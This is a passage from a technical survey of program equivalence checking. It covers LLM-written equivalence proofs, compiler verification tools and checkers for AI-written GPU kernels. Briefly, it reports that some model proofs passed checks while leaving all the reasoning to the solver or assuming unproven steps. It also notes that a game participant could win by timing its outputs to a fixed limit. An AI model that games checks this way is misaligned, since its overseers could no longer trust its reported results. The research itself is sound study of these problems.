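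Proofs are also becoming faster to produce. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write the correctness proof for one pass of CertiCoq, a verified compiler. The proof was about 7,800 lines long and took around 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months for a closely related pass, but the model used their finished proof as a template.

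### Automatic proofs for new compilers

In November 2026, Chlipala announced a tool that uses e-graphs to prove whole compilers correct. The paper, with Dustin Jamner as first author, is due to appear in January at POPL 2027, a programming languages conference. The tool can take the definition of a compiler for a language it has never handled and needs no proof hints. Chlipala thinks it is the first general tool to do this. Two earlier systems, Cobalt and Rhodium, automated such proofs only for fixed languages.

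*Pyrosome*, an earlier framework from the same group, shows how compiler correctness can become a question about equations. Jamner, Kammer and colleagues (2025), in *Pyrosome*, define each language by a list of rules that say which programs are equal. Suppose the source language has these two:

if true then p else q = p  and  if false then p else q = q

A compiler translates true to 1, false to 0, and "if b then p else q" to ifzero(b, q, p), after translating the parts. In the target language, ifzero(0, x, y) = x and ifzero(1, x, y) = y. To prove the compiler correct, we translate both sides of each source rule and show that the results are equal in the target language. The rule "if true then p else q" = p becomes ifzero(1, q, p) = p, and the rule "if false then p else q" = q becomes ifzero(0, q, p) = q. Both follow directly from the target equations. These two checks cover every program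 in the source language because every equality between source programs comes from these two rules. E-graphs are well suited to such checks.

A compiler that turned every program into 0 would pass these checks too, so we also need to make sure that different results stay different, as 1 and 0 do here.

Chlipala illustrates the announcement with two stages of a compiler for functional languages. The first stage removes the need for functions to return. Each function receives an extra argument k, called a continuation, and passes its result to k:

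```
before:   next(n):      return double(n) + 1

after:    next(n, k):   define rest(m): k(m + 1)
                        double(n, rest)
```

The inner function `rest` uses k, which belongs to the function around it, and processors don't directly support this. The second stage, closure conversion, therefore packs `rest` together with a record of the outside values it needs.

Chlipala points out that these compilers are very different from GCC or Clang. They translate programs through a series of typed languages, and the types rule out crashes at each stage. The languages used to test *Pyrosome* were also small. The largest had functions that work on any type, recursion, natural numbers and a global memory, and another was an imperative language. Jamner and colleagues concentrated on translating between languages, although they note that optimisations within one language make up the bulk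 of most practical compilers.

They also deliberately define equality narrowly. They describe a function that takes f and x, calls f on false, ignores the result, and returns f(x). In a language where every function halts and has no side effects, the extra call makes no difference, but this does not follow from their rules. If someone later adds recursion to the language, f may run forever on false, so the extra call can change the result. Equalities that do follow from the rules still hold after any such extension, so adding a feature requires new proofs only for that feature. However, an optimiser limited to these rules cannot remove the extra call even where removing it is safe.

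### Programs that the rules cannot reach

Fiat Cryptography, a project Chlipala worked on, used proven derivation to generate arithmetic code that all major web browsers now use for encrypted connections.

The method can produce only programs that it can derive from the original by applying its rules. Algebraic rules for single operations cannot turn `sum_loop` into `sum_formula`, because no finite number of such steps removes a loop that runs n times. Someone has to add a rule that replaces the sum of the numbers from 1 to n with n(n + 1)/2, and prove it by induction. The optimiser can then use the rule wherever such a sum occurs. Zucker's tool supports rules about whole sums, such as moving a constant factor outside the sum.

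Larger rule sets reach more programs but make the e-graph grow faster, so it becomes important to choose which rules to apply first. *LLM-Guided Strategy Synthesis for Scalable Equality Saturation* (2026) uses language models to help devise strategies for this choice. Using an unreliable model here is safe because a poor strategy wastes time but cannot make a true rule produce a wrong program.

An unrestricted search, by contrast, returns a finished program with no derivation. Strassen's scheme for multiplying 2×2 matrices is easy to check by expanding its products. Deriving it from the ordinary method would mean adding and subtracting extra products that later cancel, and the rules do not indicate which ones to add. A language model that rewrites code freely also returns a program without a derivation. Unless it supplies the steps or some other proof, the original and the rewrite still have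 to be compared by testing, with a solver or by searching for an invariant.

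## Equivalence proofs written by language models

A language model that rewrites a program can also give a verdict, such as "equivalent", or write a proof that the two programs are equivalent. Accepting the verdict means trusting the model, but another program can check the proof. A proof that passes is as reliable as the checker, even if the model is often wrong.

### How often the verdicts are right

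Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, asked 17 models whether pairs of programs were equivalent. The 2,400 pairs fell into six categories. Half the pairs in each were equivalent, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 78.0% overall.

| Pairs | Best score of any model |
|---|---|
| Python contest solutions with renamed variables | 91.5% |
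| short machine-code routines, before and after superoptimisation | 84.5% |
| Python contest solutions that use different algorithms | 84.2% |
| different algorithms and renamed variables | 83.2% |
| C programs, before and after the removal of some code | 68.8% |
| graphics-chip programs with rearranged loops | 62.3% |

The models often judged equivalent programs to be different when their text differed greatly. On the GPU programs, o3-mini correctly identified 90.5% of the pairs that differed in function but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. The differing pairs were also easy to spot because they came from programs for different tasks.

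A model could give the correct verdict without having understood the code. o3-mini correctly judged two programs that multiply a matrix by a vector to be equivalent. The researchers then deleted one of two commands that make parallel threads wait for each other. o3-mini still judged the programs equivalent, even though some threads could now read data before others had written it.

Newer models have scored higher on another test, but the scores are not comparable with EquiBench's. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues asked five models whether the programs in each of 200 pairs were equivalent. All the pairs were, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. Overall, 90.6% of the models' answers were correct, and GPT-6.1 Sol got every pair right.

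### Differences that anyone can confirm

A model that answers "different" can support its verdict with a counterexample, an input on which the two programs' outputs differ. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, turned this into a training game. One model, "Alice", receives a program P and writes an inequivalent program Q, along with a counterexample. The game's software runs both programs on that input and discards the pair if the outputs match. A second model, "Bob", sees only P and Q and has to find a counterexample.

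In one example, P finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum and returns its length. It keeps a running sum and resets it to 0 whenever it becomes negative. Alice's version leaves out the reset. For the list −2, 1, 1, P returns 2 and Alice's version returns 1, but the two agree on every list without negative numbers. One round of training raised Bob's success rate from 88.4% to 91.7% on programs that neither model had seen.

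The game has no way to confirm that a program runs forever, so it uses a time limit. The limit varies at random because, with a fixed limit, Alice could win by writing a program that waits just long enough and then returns the same output as P. Miceli Barone and colleagues describe inequivalence as semi-decidable, but this is true only for total programs.

A later version of the game by Poon and Miceli Barone (2026) adds equivalent pairs of programs with proofs in Liquid Haskell, a system for checking logical conditions on Haskell programs. The equivalence proofs accounted for most of the improvement in the models' reasoning about code.

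### A correct verdict with a false step

Wang and colleagues asked models to explain their verdicts too. One pair consisted of the Mandelbrot program from the first section and its optimised version. Here the numbers are whole, so rounding plays no part. Both programs go through a row of pixels and, for each one, start x and y at 0 and update them repeatedly. In outline:

```
original:                                optimised:
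x, y = 0, 0                              x, y = 0, 0;  first = true
while pixels remain:                     while pixels remain:
    update x and y repeatedly                if not first: x, y = 0, 0
    go to the next pixel                     update x and y repeatedly
    if pixels remain: x, y = 0, 0            go to the next pixel

first = false
```

Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered that the programs are equivalent, but in its explanation it wrongly claimed that x and y have the same values in both programs whenever the outer loop starts a new iteration. The original resets them at the end of one pixel, while the optimised version resets them at the start of the next. For one choice of inputs, x is 0 in the original and 5 in the optimised version when the second iteration starts.

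A correct coupling invariant needs three cases. Before the first pixel, x and y are 0 in both programs. Between pixels, they are 0 in the original and can have any value in the optimised version. After the last pixel, each has the same value in both programs. GPT-6.1 Sol's explanation left out the case between pixels, although its argument depended on it.

Both models later produced formal equivalence proofs for this pair that passed every check. Sol succeeded on its first attempt. Opus at first proved only that the programs start in matching states and assumed the rest. When the researchers' system prompted Opus to prove the assumption, it found the three-case invariant.

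### Proofs in a format that a program can check

The proof format is based on relational Hoare logic. Each step names a rule, the earlier steps it uses, and a conclusion about two pieces of code. Part of that conclusion is that the two pieces halt on the same inputs, so a finished proof establishes equivalence and not just partial equivalence. The model specifies how to divide the programs and which invariants to use, and it can leave a step as an explicit assumption.

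A proof counts as accepted if it passes four checks:

1. Every step follows its rule.
2. The SMT solver cvc5 confirms that each step provides what the next one needs.
3. cvc5 confirms any assumptions that remain.
4. The last step states that the two whole programs are equivalent.

Wang and colleagues invented two small languages so that the models could not rely on familiar conventions, and wrote 100 pairs of programs in each. Both languages use unusual symbols, such as □ for addition. The second also reverses conditions, so a loop repeats while its condition is false.

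Each model first wrote a proof without feedback. In a second test, it had to prove its assumptions as separate tasks, received feedback on which steps had failed, and could revise the whole proof up to twice. For the proofs accepted without feedback, the last column of the table shows how much of the code the models covered only by assumptions.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Accepted without feedback | Accepted with feedback | Code covered by assumptions |
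|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% | over 97% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | about 50% | 94% |
| All five | 90.6% | 56.4% | 79.7% | – |

Without feedback, the proof acceptance rate in a single language ranged from 36% (Luna, with reversed conditions) to 94% (Sol, in both languages). The quality of a model's verdicts was a poor guide to how many of its proofs were accepted. Qwen had the second-best verdicts but the fewest accepted proofs.

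Some failures had little to do with reasoning. Of Opus's 200 first responses, 58 were malformed, which helps explain why feedback improved its score so much. Other proofs contained false assumptions. In one of GLM's proofs, the first loop computed w = c × f and the second computed w = c × 2. These agree if f is 2, but GLM left that condition out of its invariant. If c = −3 and f = −1, for example, the results are 3 and −6.

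A proof can also fail when all its assumptions are true. In 23 of Luna's first responses, cvc5 confirmed every assumption, but the steps did not form a valid proof. Usually, Luna had not shown enough about one piece of code to support the reasoning about the next.

A proof can be accepted even when the model did little of the proving. Of Luna's 81 proofs accepted without feedback, 38 derived nothing about any statement in the programs and left all of that to cvc5. The same was true of 50 of Qwen's 80.

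Proofs that rely on cvc5 in this way are bounded, so they may not hold for larger numbers or longer runs. The solver used 16-bit numbers and copied each loop body between 10 and 80 times. If it could not decide a claim, it tried again with inputs from −7 to 7. The study also kept only pairs that cvc5 could confirm within its bounds, so it did not test whether models can prove equivalences that are too hard for a solver.

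Each model also judged individual claims from its own proofs, as a test of whether it could replace the solver. The models agreed with cvc5 on 98.8% of the claims, but nearly all of the claims were true. Of the 411 that cvc5 had refuted, the models accepted 27, or 6.6%. At that rate, a search that kept proposing false claims would have one accepted about every 15 attempts.

### Lean proofs about compiler rewrites

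Liao and colleagues built Trivet, a tool for LLVM, to handle rewrites that solvers cannot settle. It checks refinement and works on two tasks in parallel.

- **Proving the rewrite correct.** Ordinary software writes an outline of a Lean proof. It divides the proof into cases according to where undefined behaviour can occur and completes the routine cases. GPT-5.5 fills the remaining gaps, which usually means proving that the results are equal and that the new code adds no undefined behaviour. If Lean rejects an attempt, the model uses the error messages to revise it.
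- **Proving it wrong.** GPT-5.5 proposes an input and, if necessary, a word width. Trivet turns the proposal into a Lean proof that the new code does not refine the old code. The model has five attempts.

The first proof that Lean accepts determines the verdict. Trivet also checks that the model has not changed the programs or the theorem, added axioms, or used `sorry`, which tells Lean to accept a statement without proof.

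Trivet settled 147 of 148 rewrites. Alive2, the solver-based checker described earlier, had the same limit of two hours for each rewrite.

| Rewrites | Trivet | Alive2 |
|---|---|---|
| no loops, fixed word width, valid | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| no loops, fixed word width, invalid | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| no loops, any word width, valid | 30 of 30 | not supported |
| no loops, any word width, invalid | 30 of 30 | not supported |
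| with a loop, valid | 14 of 14 | not tested |
| with a loop, invalid | 13 of 14 | not tested |

The first row overstates Trivet's advantage in everyday use, because half of these rewrites are the hard ones mentioned earlier. On the ordinary half, Alive2 was much faster than Trivet, whose median time was nearly eight minutes, so it makes sense to try Alive2 first and use Trivet if Alive2 times out. Trivet's main advantage is that one proof can cover every word width.

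Trivet can also prove facts about loops for any number of rounds. In one test, the compiler replaces a loop with a single division:

```
before:   x = n / a                     after:   return n / (a * b)
          q = 0
          while x >= b:
              x = x - b
              q = q + 1
          return q
```

All divisions round down, and the rewrite applies only if a × b is not zero and does not overflow. For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 5, the loop starts at x = 33 and subtracts 5 six times. The other version computes 100/15, which also rounds down to 6. The model has to find an invariant, and here it is

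q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a × b)⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At the start, q is 0 and x is ⌊n/a⌋. The equation holds because dividing by a and then by b, rounding down each time, gives the same result as dividing once by a × b. Each round raises q by 1 and lowers ⌊x/b⌋ by 1. At the end, x is less than b, so ⌊x/b⌋ is 0 and q is the result of the single division.

So far, Trivet handles only one kind of rewrite with loops, in which the original consists of a single simple loop and the new version has none. Proofs about more complicated control flow need more invariants, and Trivet cannot yet write outlines for such proofs. It also supports only integer operations, not floating-point numbers or memory.

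Trivet failed to settle only one rewrite, which replaces a loop that adds x to a running total n times with the product x × n. This rewrite is invalid because it changes the result when n is 0 and x is poison, LLVM's marker for an undefined value. The loop never runs, so the original returns 0, but the new version multiplies poison by 0 and returns poison. GPT-5.5 did not find this counterexample in five attempts, so Trivet returned no verdict when it should have refuted the rewrite.

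The outlines made a large difference. Without them, GPT-5.5 had to write whole proofs itself, and it settled 121 of the 148 rewrites. For valid loop-free rewrites that it could prove with or without an outline, having one cut the average cost from $13.23 to $1.47.

### Why the prover can be unreliable

A system that uses a model to compare two programs can work like this:

```
compare(P, Q):   ask the model for a proof or a counterexample
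                 if the checker accepts a proof:            return "equivalent"
                 if P and Q give different outputs on
                 the counterexample within a time limit:    return "different"
                 otherwise:                                 return "unknown"
```

If the checker accepts only correct proofs, `compare` never gives a false verdict, even if the model produces random text. A bad model only makes "unknown" more common. Repeated attempts cannot get a false proof past the checker, whereas a model used in place of the checker will eventually accept a false claim.

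Nobody has to read the proofs, so they can be extremely long. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These are not equivalence proofs, because a program can satisfy a security property, such as never writing outside its own memory, and still return wrong results.

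Better models do not make equivalence decidable. With a time limit, `compare` is a program that always halts, so the impossibility proof applies to it, and it must answer "unknown" for some pairs. A computer listing every theorem that follows from a fixed set of axioms would eventually reach anything a model can prove from them. But a good model may find a 1,000-character proof in minutes, while the listing would take far too long, because there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length to try if each character has 100 possible values.

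Better models therefore increase the number of pairs that people can settle in practice. They cannot help with equivalent pairs that have no proof from the chosen axioms, such as `alarm` and `zero` for some programs M. A model could suggest a new axiom that makes a proof possible, but the checker cannot determine whether the axiom is true.

### What users still have to trust

The guarantee depends on the checker. Lean's kernel is small so that people can examine it closely, but it has had errors too. In August 2026, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, published a postmortem of a soundness bug in the kernel. Such a bug can let Lean accept a proof of a false statement, and one false statement can be enough to "prove" any two programs equivalent, as a false rewrite rule can. Earlier proofs may have depended on the bug, but people can recheck them with the corrected kernel.

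In response to such bugs, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that a Lean proof is meaningful evidence for a result but not a guarantee. For AI-written proofs, the blog recommends first checking that the theorem is stated correctly and then compiling the code oneself, which can require powerful hardware. The blogger could compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

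Other checkers require users to trust more code. Wang and colleagues' system has about 31,000 lines of Python and also depends on cvc5.

A Lean proof applies to a mathematical description of a program, so the description has to match the real program. Trivet relies on a Lean definition of LLVM's instructions, which its developers had to extend. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used automatic tools to translate cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, where AI systems proved it correct. If the translation changed what the code does, the proofs would not apply to the original Rust code.

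The software that runs a proven program can also be faulty. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes tests of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The error was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports compiled Lean programs, and the proof did not cover the runtime.

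Even a checker that only runs two programs and compares their outputs can be wrong. An early version of the inequivalence game checked whether two outputs were the same object in Python's memory instead of whether they had the same value. Two separate lists can both contain 1, 2 and 3, so the software sometimes reported a difference where there was none. A model trained on these faulty examples seemed to improve from 2.8% to 7.4% on a test of understanding code with swapped function names. After Miceli Barone and colleagues fixed the error and retrained the model, it scored 2.5%.

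## Checking optimised GPU code against a reference

Language models now rewrite a lot of code for graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in AI systems. This code suits equivalence checking unusually well, because a trusted reference program normally exists and the loops rarely depend on the data. Since 2025, researchers have used these features to build checkers, which have found hundreds of errors in code that had passed its tests.

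### GPU kernels and why people keep rewriting them

A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of threads run at the same time. Each thread has a number, which it uses to choose its part of the data. The threads form blocks, and threads in the same block can exchange values through a small, fast shared memory. A barrier makes each thread wait until the others have reached the same point. If one thread writes to a memory cell that another reads or writes, and nothing fixes the order of the two accesses, the kernel has a data race and its result may change from run to run.

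A large language model needs only a few dozen operations, such as matrix multiplication and softmax. Vu and Tan (2026) explain in *RACER* that programmers rewrite the kernels that implement them for each new generation of chips, number format and programming language, always for speed. The best kernels still take expert teams months for each chip design, according to *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026).

AI systems write some optimised GPU code, with mixed results. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), coding agents wrote code that outperformed both PyTorch and an optimised library, although people had to redirect the agents when they got stuck. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six agents on workloads from real data centres, and none matched the kernels already in use there.

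Each of these operations has an exact mathematical definition, and PyTorch usually provides a trusted implementation that can serve as the reference program for a new kernel.

### From thousands of threads to finite formulas

Equivalence is undecidable in general because a program can run for an unknown number of steps. For most machine-learning kernels the number is known, because their programmers fix the sizes of all tensors (arrays of numbers) in advance and the loops count up to these sizes. In these kernels, a branch or a memory address can depend on the thread's number but not on the data.

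A checker can therefore unroll every loop, which leaves each thread with a fixed list of instructions. Each output is then a finite formula in the inputs. For example, a kernel might add four numbers in order, as ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃, while a faster one has two threads add two numbers each, which gives (x₀ + x₂) + (x₁ + x₃). The kernels are equivalent if their formulas for every output are equal.

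Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) note in *The Output-Space Hypothesis* that every task in the first three levels of KernelBench, the standard benchmark for AI-written kernels, meets these conditions. Sorting does not meet them, because it compares data values to decide which numbers to swap. A proof also covers only the chosen sizes, so a kernel proved correct for rows of 4 numbers may still fail on rows of 5.

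### Volta and two softmax programs

Volta, the checker from *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, compares two kernels in the machine-level language that NVIDIA's compilers produce. In the paper's main example, both kernels compute the softmax of four numbers, and thread i produces y[i].

```
plain, thread i:                 online, thread i:
  buf[i] = exp(x[i])               m = -infinity
  barrier                          d = 0
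  sum = 0                          for j from 0 to 3:
  for j from 0 to 3:                   new = max(m, x[j])
      sum = sum + buf[j]               d = d * exp(m - new) + exp(x[j] - new)
  y[i] = buf[i] / sum                  m = new
                                   y[i] = exp(x[i] - m) / d
```

The plain version stores all the exponentials in shared memory and then adds them up. The online version goes through the numbers once and keeps the largest so far in m. Whenever m changes, it rescales the running total d to match. FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up language models, uses this rescaling to process a long row in pieces.

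Volta first runs each kernel symbolically. It runs thread 0 up to the barrier, then thread 1, and so on, and records which threads read or write each memory cell. If the plain version had no barrier, thread 0 could read buf[1] before thread 1 had written it, and Volta would report a race.

Even two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders. Volta needs to try only one because, by a theorem called confluence, if one order finishes without a race or a deadlock, every order finishes with the same result. This holds because steps of different threads between barriers either use different cells or only read the same ones, so swapping them changes nothing. The researchers checked the theorem in the proof assistant Agda.

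The next step is to compare the formulas. With only two input numbers and M for the larger of them, the two versions of the first output are

e^(x₀) / (e^(x₀) + e^(x₁))  and  e^(x₀ − M) / (e^(x₀ − M) + e^(x₁ − M))

To compare two fractions, Volta can multiply each numerator by the other fraction's denominator. Here both products expand to e^(2x₀ − M) + e^(x₀ + x₁ − M), so the fractions are equal.

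### Why these formulas are decidable

Volta's researchers proved that an algorithm can decide whether a formula of the following kind is zero for all inputs:

p₁e^(h₁) + p₂e^(h₂) + … + pₘe^(hₘ)

Each p and h is a polynomial in the inputs. The algorithm first moves constants out of the exponents, so that e^(x + 1) becomes e × e^x, and combines terms with the same exponent. The formula is then zero everywhere exactly when every p is the zero polynomial.

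To see why, suppose that there is only one variable x and that the formula is zero everywhere. If we divide it by the exponential that eventually grows fastest, all the other terms shrink towards 0 as x increases. The polynomial in front of the fastest exponential must then shrink towards 0 as well, and only the zero polynomial does that. The same argument then applies to the remaining terms. With several variables, one can replace each by a random multiple of a single new variable, which almost surely keeps different exponents different. Richardson's undecidability theorem doesn't apply here because these formulas contain no sine.

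For kernels whose outputs reduce to such formulas, the researchers prove that Volta's method is sound and complete. If the two formulas differ, some real-number input gives different outputs. The proof does not formally cover max, which the online softmax needs, although Volta has simplification rules for it. The proof also does not cover an exponential inside another exponent, as in a softmax of a softmax. Volta rejects square roots of unknown values and kernels that use asynchronous operations.

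More seriously, Volta compares only the first thread block of each kernel and assumes the others behave alike. It could therefore miss an error in the last block, which often has less data to process. It also cannot compare kernels that divide the outputs among their blocks differently.

Within these limits, Volta checked every kernel in its tests in less than three minutes. It proved several versions of FlashAttention equivalent to a simple version, in about 160 seconds each. It also verified a convolution kernel that a language model had made 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's, and three matrix multiplication kernels written by Claude Code. It rejected the last three of seven kernels for adding up numbers in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial, because they had races. Those three relied on groups of 32 threads running in lockstep, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

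### Dirigo checks one output for every input

A test chooses one input and checks every output. Dirigo, the checker that Biberstein and colleagues built, chooses one output position and checks it for every input. If A and B are the two programs, equivalence means that

for every position ℓ and every input x:  A(x)[ℓ] = B(x)[ℓ]

Once ℓ is fixed, all calculations with thread numbers and addresses become constants. Dirigo works backwards from ℓ to the inputs that affect it and uses the solver Z3 to check whether the two remaining formulas can differ. It can then repeat this for other positions. Unlike Volta, it accepts a PyTorch program as the reference, and the new kernel may merge several PyTorch operations into one.

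The approach relies on an assumption called the output-space hypothesis, which is that a bug usually affects most output positions, even if only a rare input triggers it. Checking a few positions would then be enough to find the bug.

One of their examples is an AI-written kernel that should add up columns of 64 numbers. Each column goes into a buffer of 256 cells, one per thread, with zeros in the unused cells. The kernel then repeatedly adds the second half of the buffer to the first. The correct code is:

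```
for s in 128, 64, 32:
    each thread t below s:  buf[t] = buf[t] + buf[t + s]
    barrier
return buf[0] + buf[1] + ... + buf[31]
```

The faulty kernel leaves out the round with s = 32. The first two rounds add only zeros, so the kernel returns the sum of the first 32 numbers and ignores the other 32.

Tests missed this because the next operation turns both the correct sum and the half sum into almost 0. Each number in the column is the smallest of 16 values, which in random tests roughly follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.13. The smallest is nearly always negative, so even half a column adds up to between about −10 and −4. The program then applies GELU, which barely changes large positive numbers but turns large negative ones into almost 0.

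The two programs' outputs would differ by more than the benchmark's tolerance of 0.01 only if the half sum were above about −2.7. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the half sum never rose above −3.7, and the programs differed by at most 0.0005. But if all 64 numbers were 0.1, the result after GELU should be 6.4, and the faulty kernel would give about 3.2. Dirigo can find the bug from any output position because it only has to check whether GELU of the full sum can differ from GELU of the half sum.

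Biberstein and colleagues ran Dirigo on 6,988 kernels from the AI CUDA Engineer collection. AI agents had written these kernels for KernelBench, and every kernel had passed differential testing.

| Result | Kernels |
|---|---|
| wrong | 600 |
| correct at every output position | 1,646 |
| correct at the positions checked, but not all checked | 1,695 |
| out of time | 1,175 |
| unsupported | 1,872 |

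At least 8.6% of the kernels that passed the tests were therefore wrong. The true share is unknown, because 44% received no verdict. Another 24% were correct at five or more positions, which suggests but does not prove that they are correct at every position. For some of these, checking every position would take years. In 221 cases, the solver found a difference that Dirigo could not reproduce by running the programs. These may be real bugs or errors in Dirigo's model of the code, and the researchers did not count them among the 600.

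Of the 600 bugs, 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, for example through races or reads outside a tensor. For the other 226, Dirigo found an input on which the kernel returns a clearly wrong result. It found 218 of these at the first position it checked. That supports the hypothesis, but the sample is biased, because a checker that looks at a few positions mostly finds bugs that affect many. One of the bugs affected about 0.1% of positions, and Dirigo found it only after checking 1,289 of them. The 600 wrong kernels also come from just 68 tasks, and many are near-copies.

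### Racer and four blind spots of testing

Vu and Tan's checker, Racer, looks for bugs in code that people already use. It compared 2,408 kernels from 41 code collections with references and found 82 bugs, of which 76 were new. By publication, developers or independent contributors had confirmed 41 of the new ones. Vu and Tan describe four reasons differential testing misses such bugs.

Random tests can miss bugs that appear only on rare inputs. The function hardshrink should return 0 for every number from −0.5 to 0.5 inclusive, but one kernel returns 0.5 for an input of exactly 0.5. Random tests almost never produce that number, whereas a solver can look for inputs at the boundary.

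A kernel's output can depend on what was already in memory. One kernel adds its results to a memory cell without first setting it to 0, so if the cell already holds c, the kernel returns the correct sum plus c. Tests can miss this error because new memory often contains zeros. Racer treats the cell's old contents as another unknown input.

A test that compares only the output tensor can miss writes outside it. One kernel always writes 4,096 numbers, even if the tensor has room for only 64. The 64 inside the tensor are correct, so the test passes, but the other 4,032 overwrite whatever comes after it in memory. Racer checks the address of every write.

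**Some errors are smaller than the tolerance.** One kernel must recover a variance v from the stored value r = 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The correct formula is v = 1/r² − ε, but the kernel adds ε and gets v + 2ε. With ε = 0.00001, the error is 0.00002, which can look like rounding. In exact arithmetic the difference is always 2ε, so Racer detects it without any tolerance.

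Vu and Tan compared Racer with Volta and with NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer, which checks for faulty memory accesses while a kernel runs. They also judged what an ideal differential tester would find if given the settings that trigger each bug, an independent reference and every possible input tensor.

| Main reason tests miss the bug | Bugs | Ideal tester | compute-sanitizer | Volta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
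| rare input | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| hidden input | 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| unchecked output | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| error below the tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| other | 52 | 40 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 82 | 47 | 18 | 9 |

Testing with any number of input tensors would still miss 35 of the bugs, because the inputs do not change what was already in memory or what the test compares. An ordinary comparison with a good reference would reveal 40 of the 52 bugs in the "other" row, but the existing tests had skipped the relevant settings, shared the same mistake or made no comparison.

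The table favours Racer because it includes only bugs that Racer helped to find. Volta scored low partly because the code in 41 cases contained an instruction it doesn't support. In other cases, the two kernels divided the work differently among their blocks, or the computation needed several kernels in a row. Racer runs all the blocks and can follow such sequences.

Running everything symbolically takes a lot of computation, so Racer reuses proofs. If the formulas for two output positions are the same except for the names of the inputs, one proof covers both. For one kernel, 16 proofs covered 8,192 outputs.

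Racer proved 1,698 of the 2,408 kernels equivalent to their references for at least one choice of sizes and settings, and found no sign of a bug in them at the other settings it tried. It refused 499, often because their control flow or addresses depended on the data. An AI agent had written some of the references, and some were the same kernel with different settings. In those comparisons, an error shared by the kernel and its reference would go unnoticed.

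### Treating floating-point numbers as real numbers

Volta, Dirigo and Racer assume that kernels calculate with exact real numbers. Without this assumption, they would have to reject almost every optimised kernel, because splitting a sum among threads changes the rounding. Programmers routinely accept such changes if the final error stays small, as *RESOLVE* (2026) points out. But a proof about real numbers can miss several kinds of error.

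The two softmax programs show one of them. Volta proves them equivalent, but they can return different results on a real chip. If two of the inputs are 100 and the others are 0, the plain version computes e^100, which is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number and becomes infinity. It then divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number") for those two inputs. The online version subtracts the largest input first and correctly returns about 0.5 for each.

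Low precision causes another kind of error. A 16-bit floating-point number has only 11 significant binary digits, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. A kernel that adds 4,096 ones, one at a time, returns 2,048 if it keeps the total in this format and 4,096 if it uses a 32-bit total. Volta ignores changes of number format, so it cannot distinguish the two versions.

Real numbers also don't include NaN or infinity. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested 2,638 AI-written kernels that had already passed their developers' checks. When some inputs were NaN or infinite, 868 of the kernels did not produce NaN and infinity in the same places as the reference. Replacing a NaN with an ordinary number can hide that a training run has gone wrong. These mismatches matter even if many of the kernels were never meant to handle such inputs, because their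 developers presented each one as a direct replacement for a particular PyTorch program.

A checker can prove equivalence for actual floating-point arithmetic if the new kernel keeps the reference's order of operations. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) treats the exponential as an unknown function, so two programs match only if they apply it to the same values. A proof then holds however the chip rounds. When a model replaced the standard exponential with a faster approximation, the checker could not prove equivalence, and the model restored the standard one. Kernels that reorder their sums need a different method. Other tools calculate an upper bound on rounding error, but Volta's researchers consider these bounds too large to be useful for reordered tensor computations.

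A practical compromise is to prove that the formulas are right and test the rounding. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) do this in *LARK*, where AI agents write the proofs and Lean checks them. Each proof shows that a kernel matches its PyTorch reference in exact arithmetic, and a separate GPU test checks whether the rounded results agree within a stated tolerance. LARK verified nine of ten kernels from widely used libraries, after adaptations that in most cases slightly changed their meaning. It rejected the tenth because one thread could read a cell while another was writing to it. This race was harmless because the kernel never used the value it read, but LARK accepts only kernels without races.

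The two checks complement each other, since the proof would expose the wrong sign in the variance formula and a test with large inputs would expose the overflow in the plain softmax. The test provides only statistical evidence about rounding, and its value depends on the tolerance. Shah and Shrestha calculate the tolerance for a sum of N numbers as roughly 4ε√N times the size of the values, where ε is now the relative precision of the number format. For 4,096 numbers in 32-bit precision, this is about 0.00003 times their size. The usual fixed tolerance of 0.01 can be hundreds of times larger.

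### Using failed checks to guide the search

Failed checks can also help an AI system write better candidates. In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) used language models to move two functions from CPUs to GPUs. The functions belong to Geant4, a toolkit for simulating particles, and calculate how a photon scatters off an electron and how an atomic nucleus breaks apart.

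A model can repeat an error even after its prompt describes it. The researchers' system therefore records each failure as a certificate, which lists the choices that conflicted, the requirement they broke and the evidence. The system checks the restriction that follows from the certificate, then blocks later candidates that repeat the same combination of choices and tries to repair them. SAT solvers learn from contradictions in much the same way, as described earlier.

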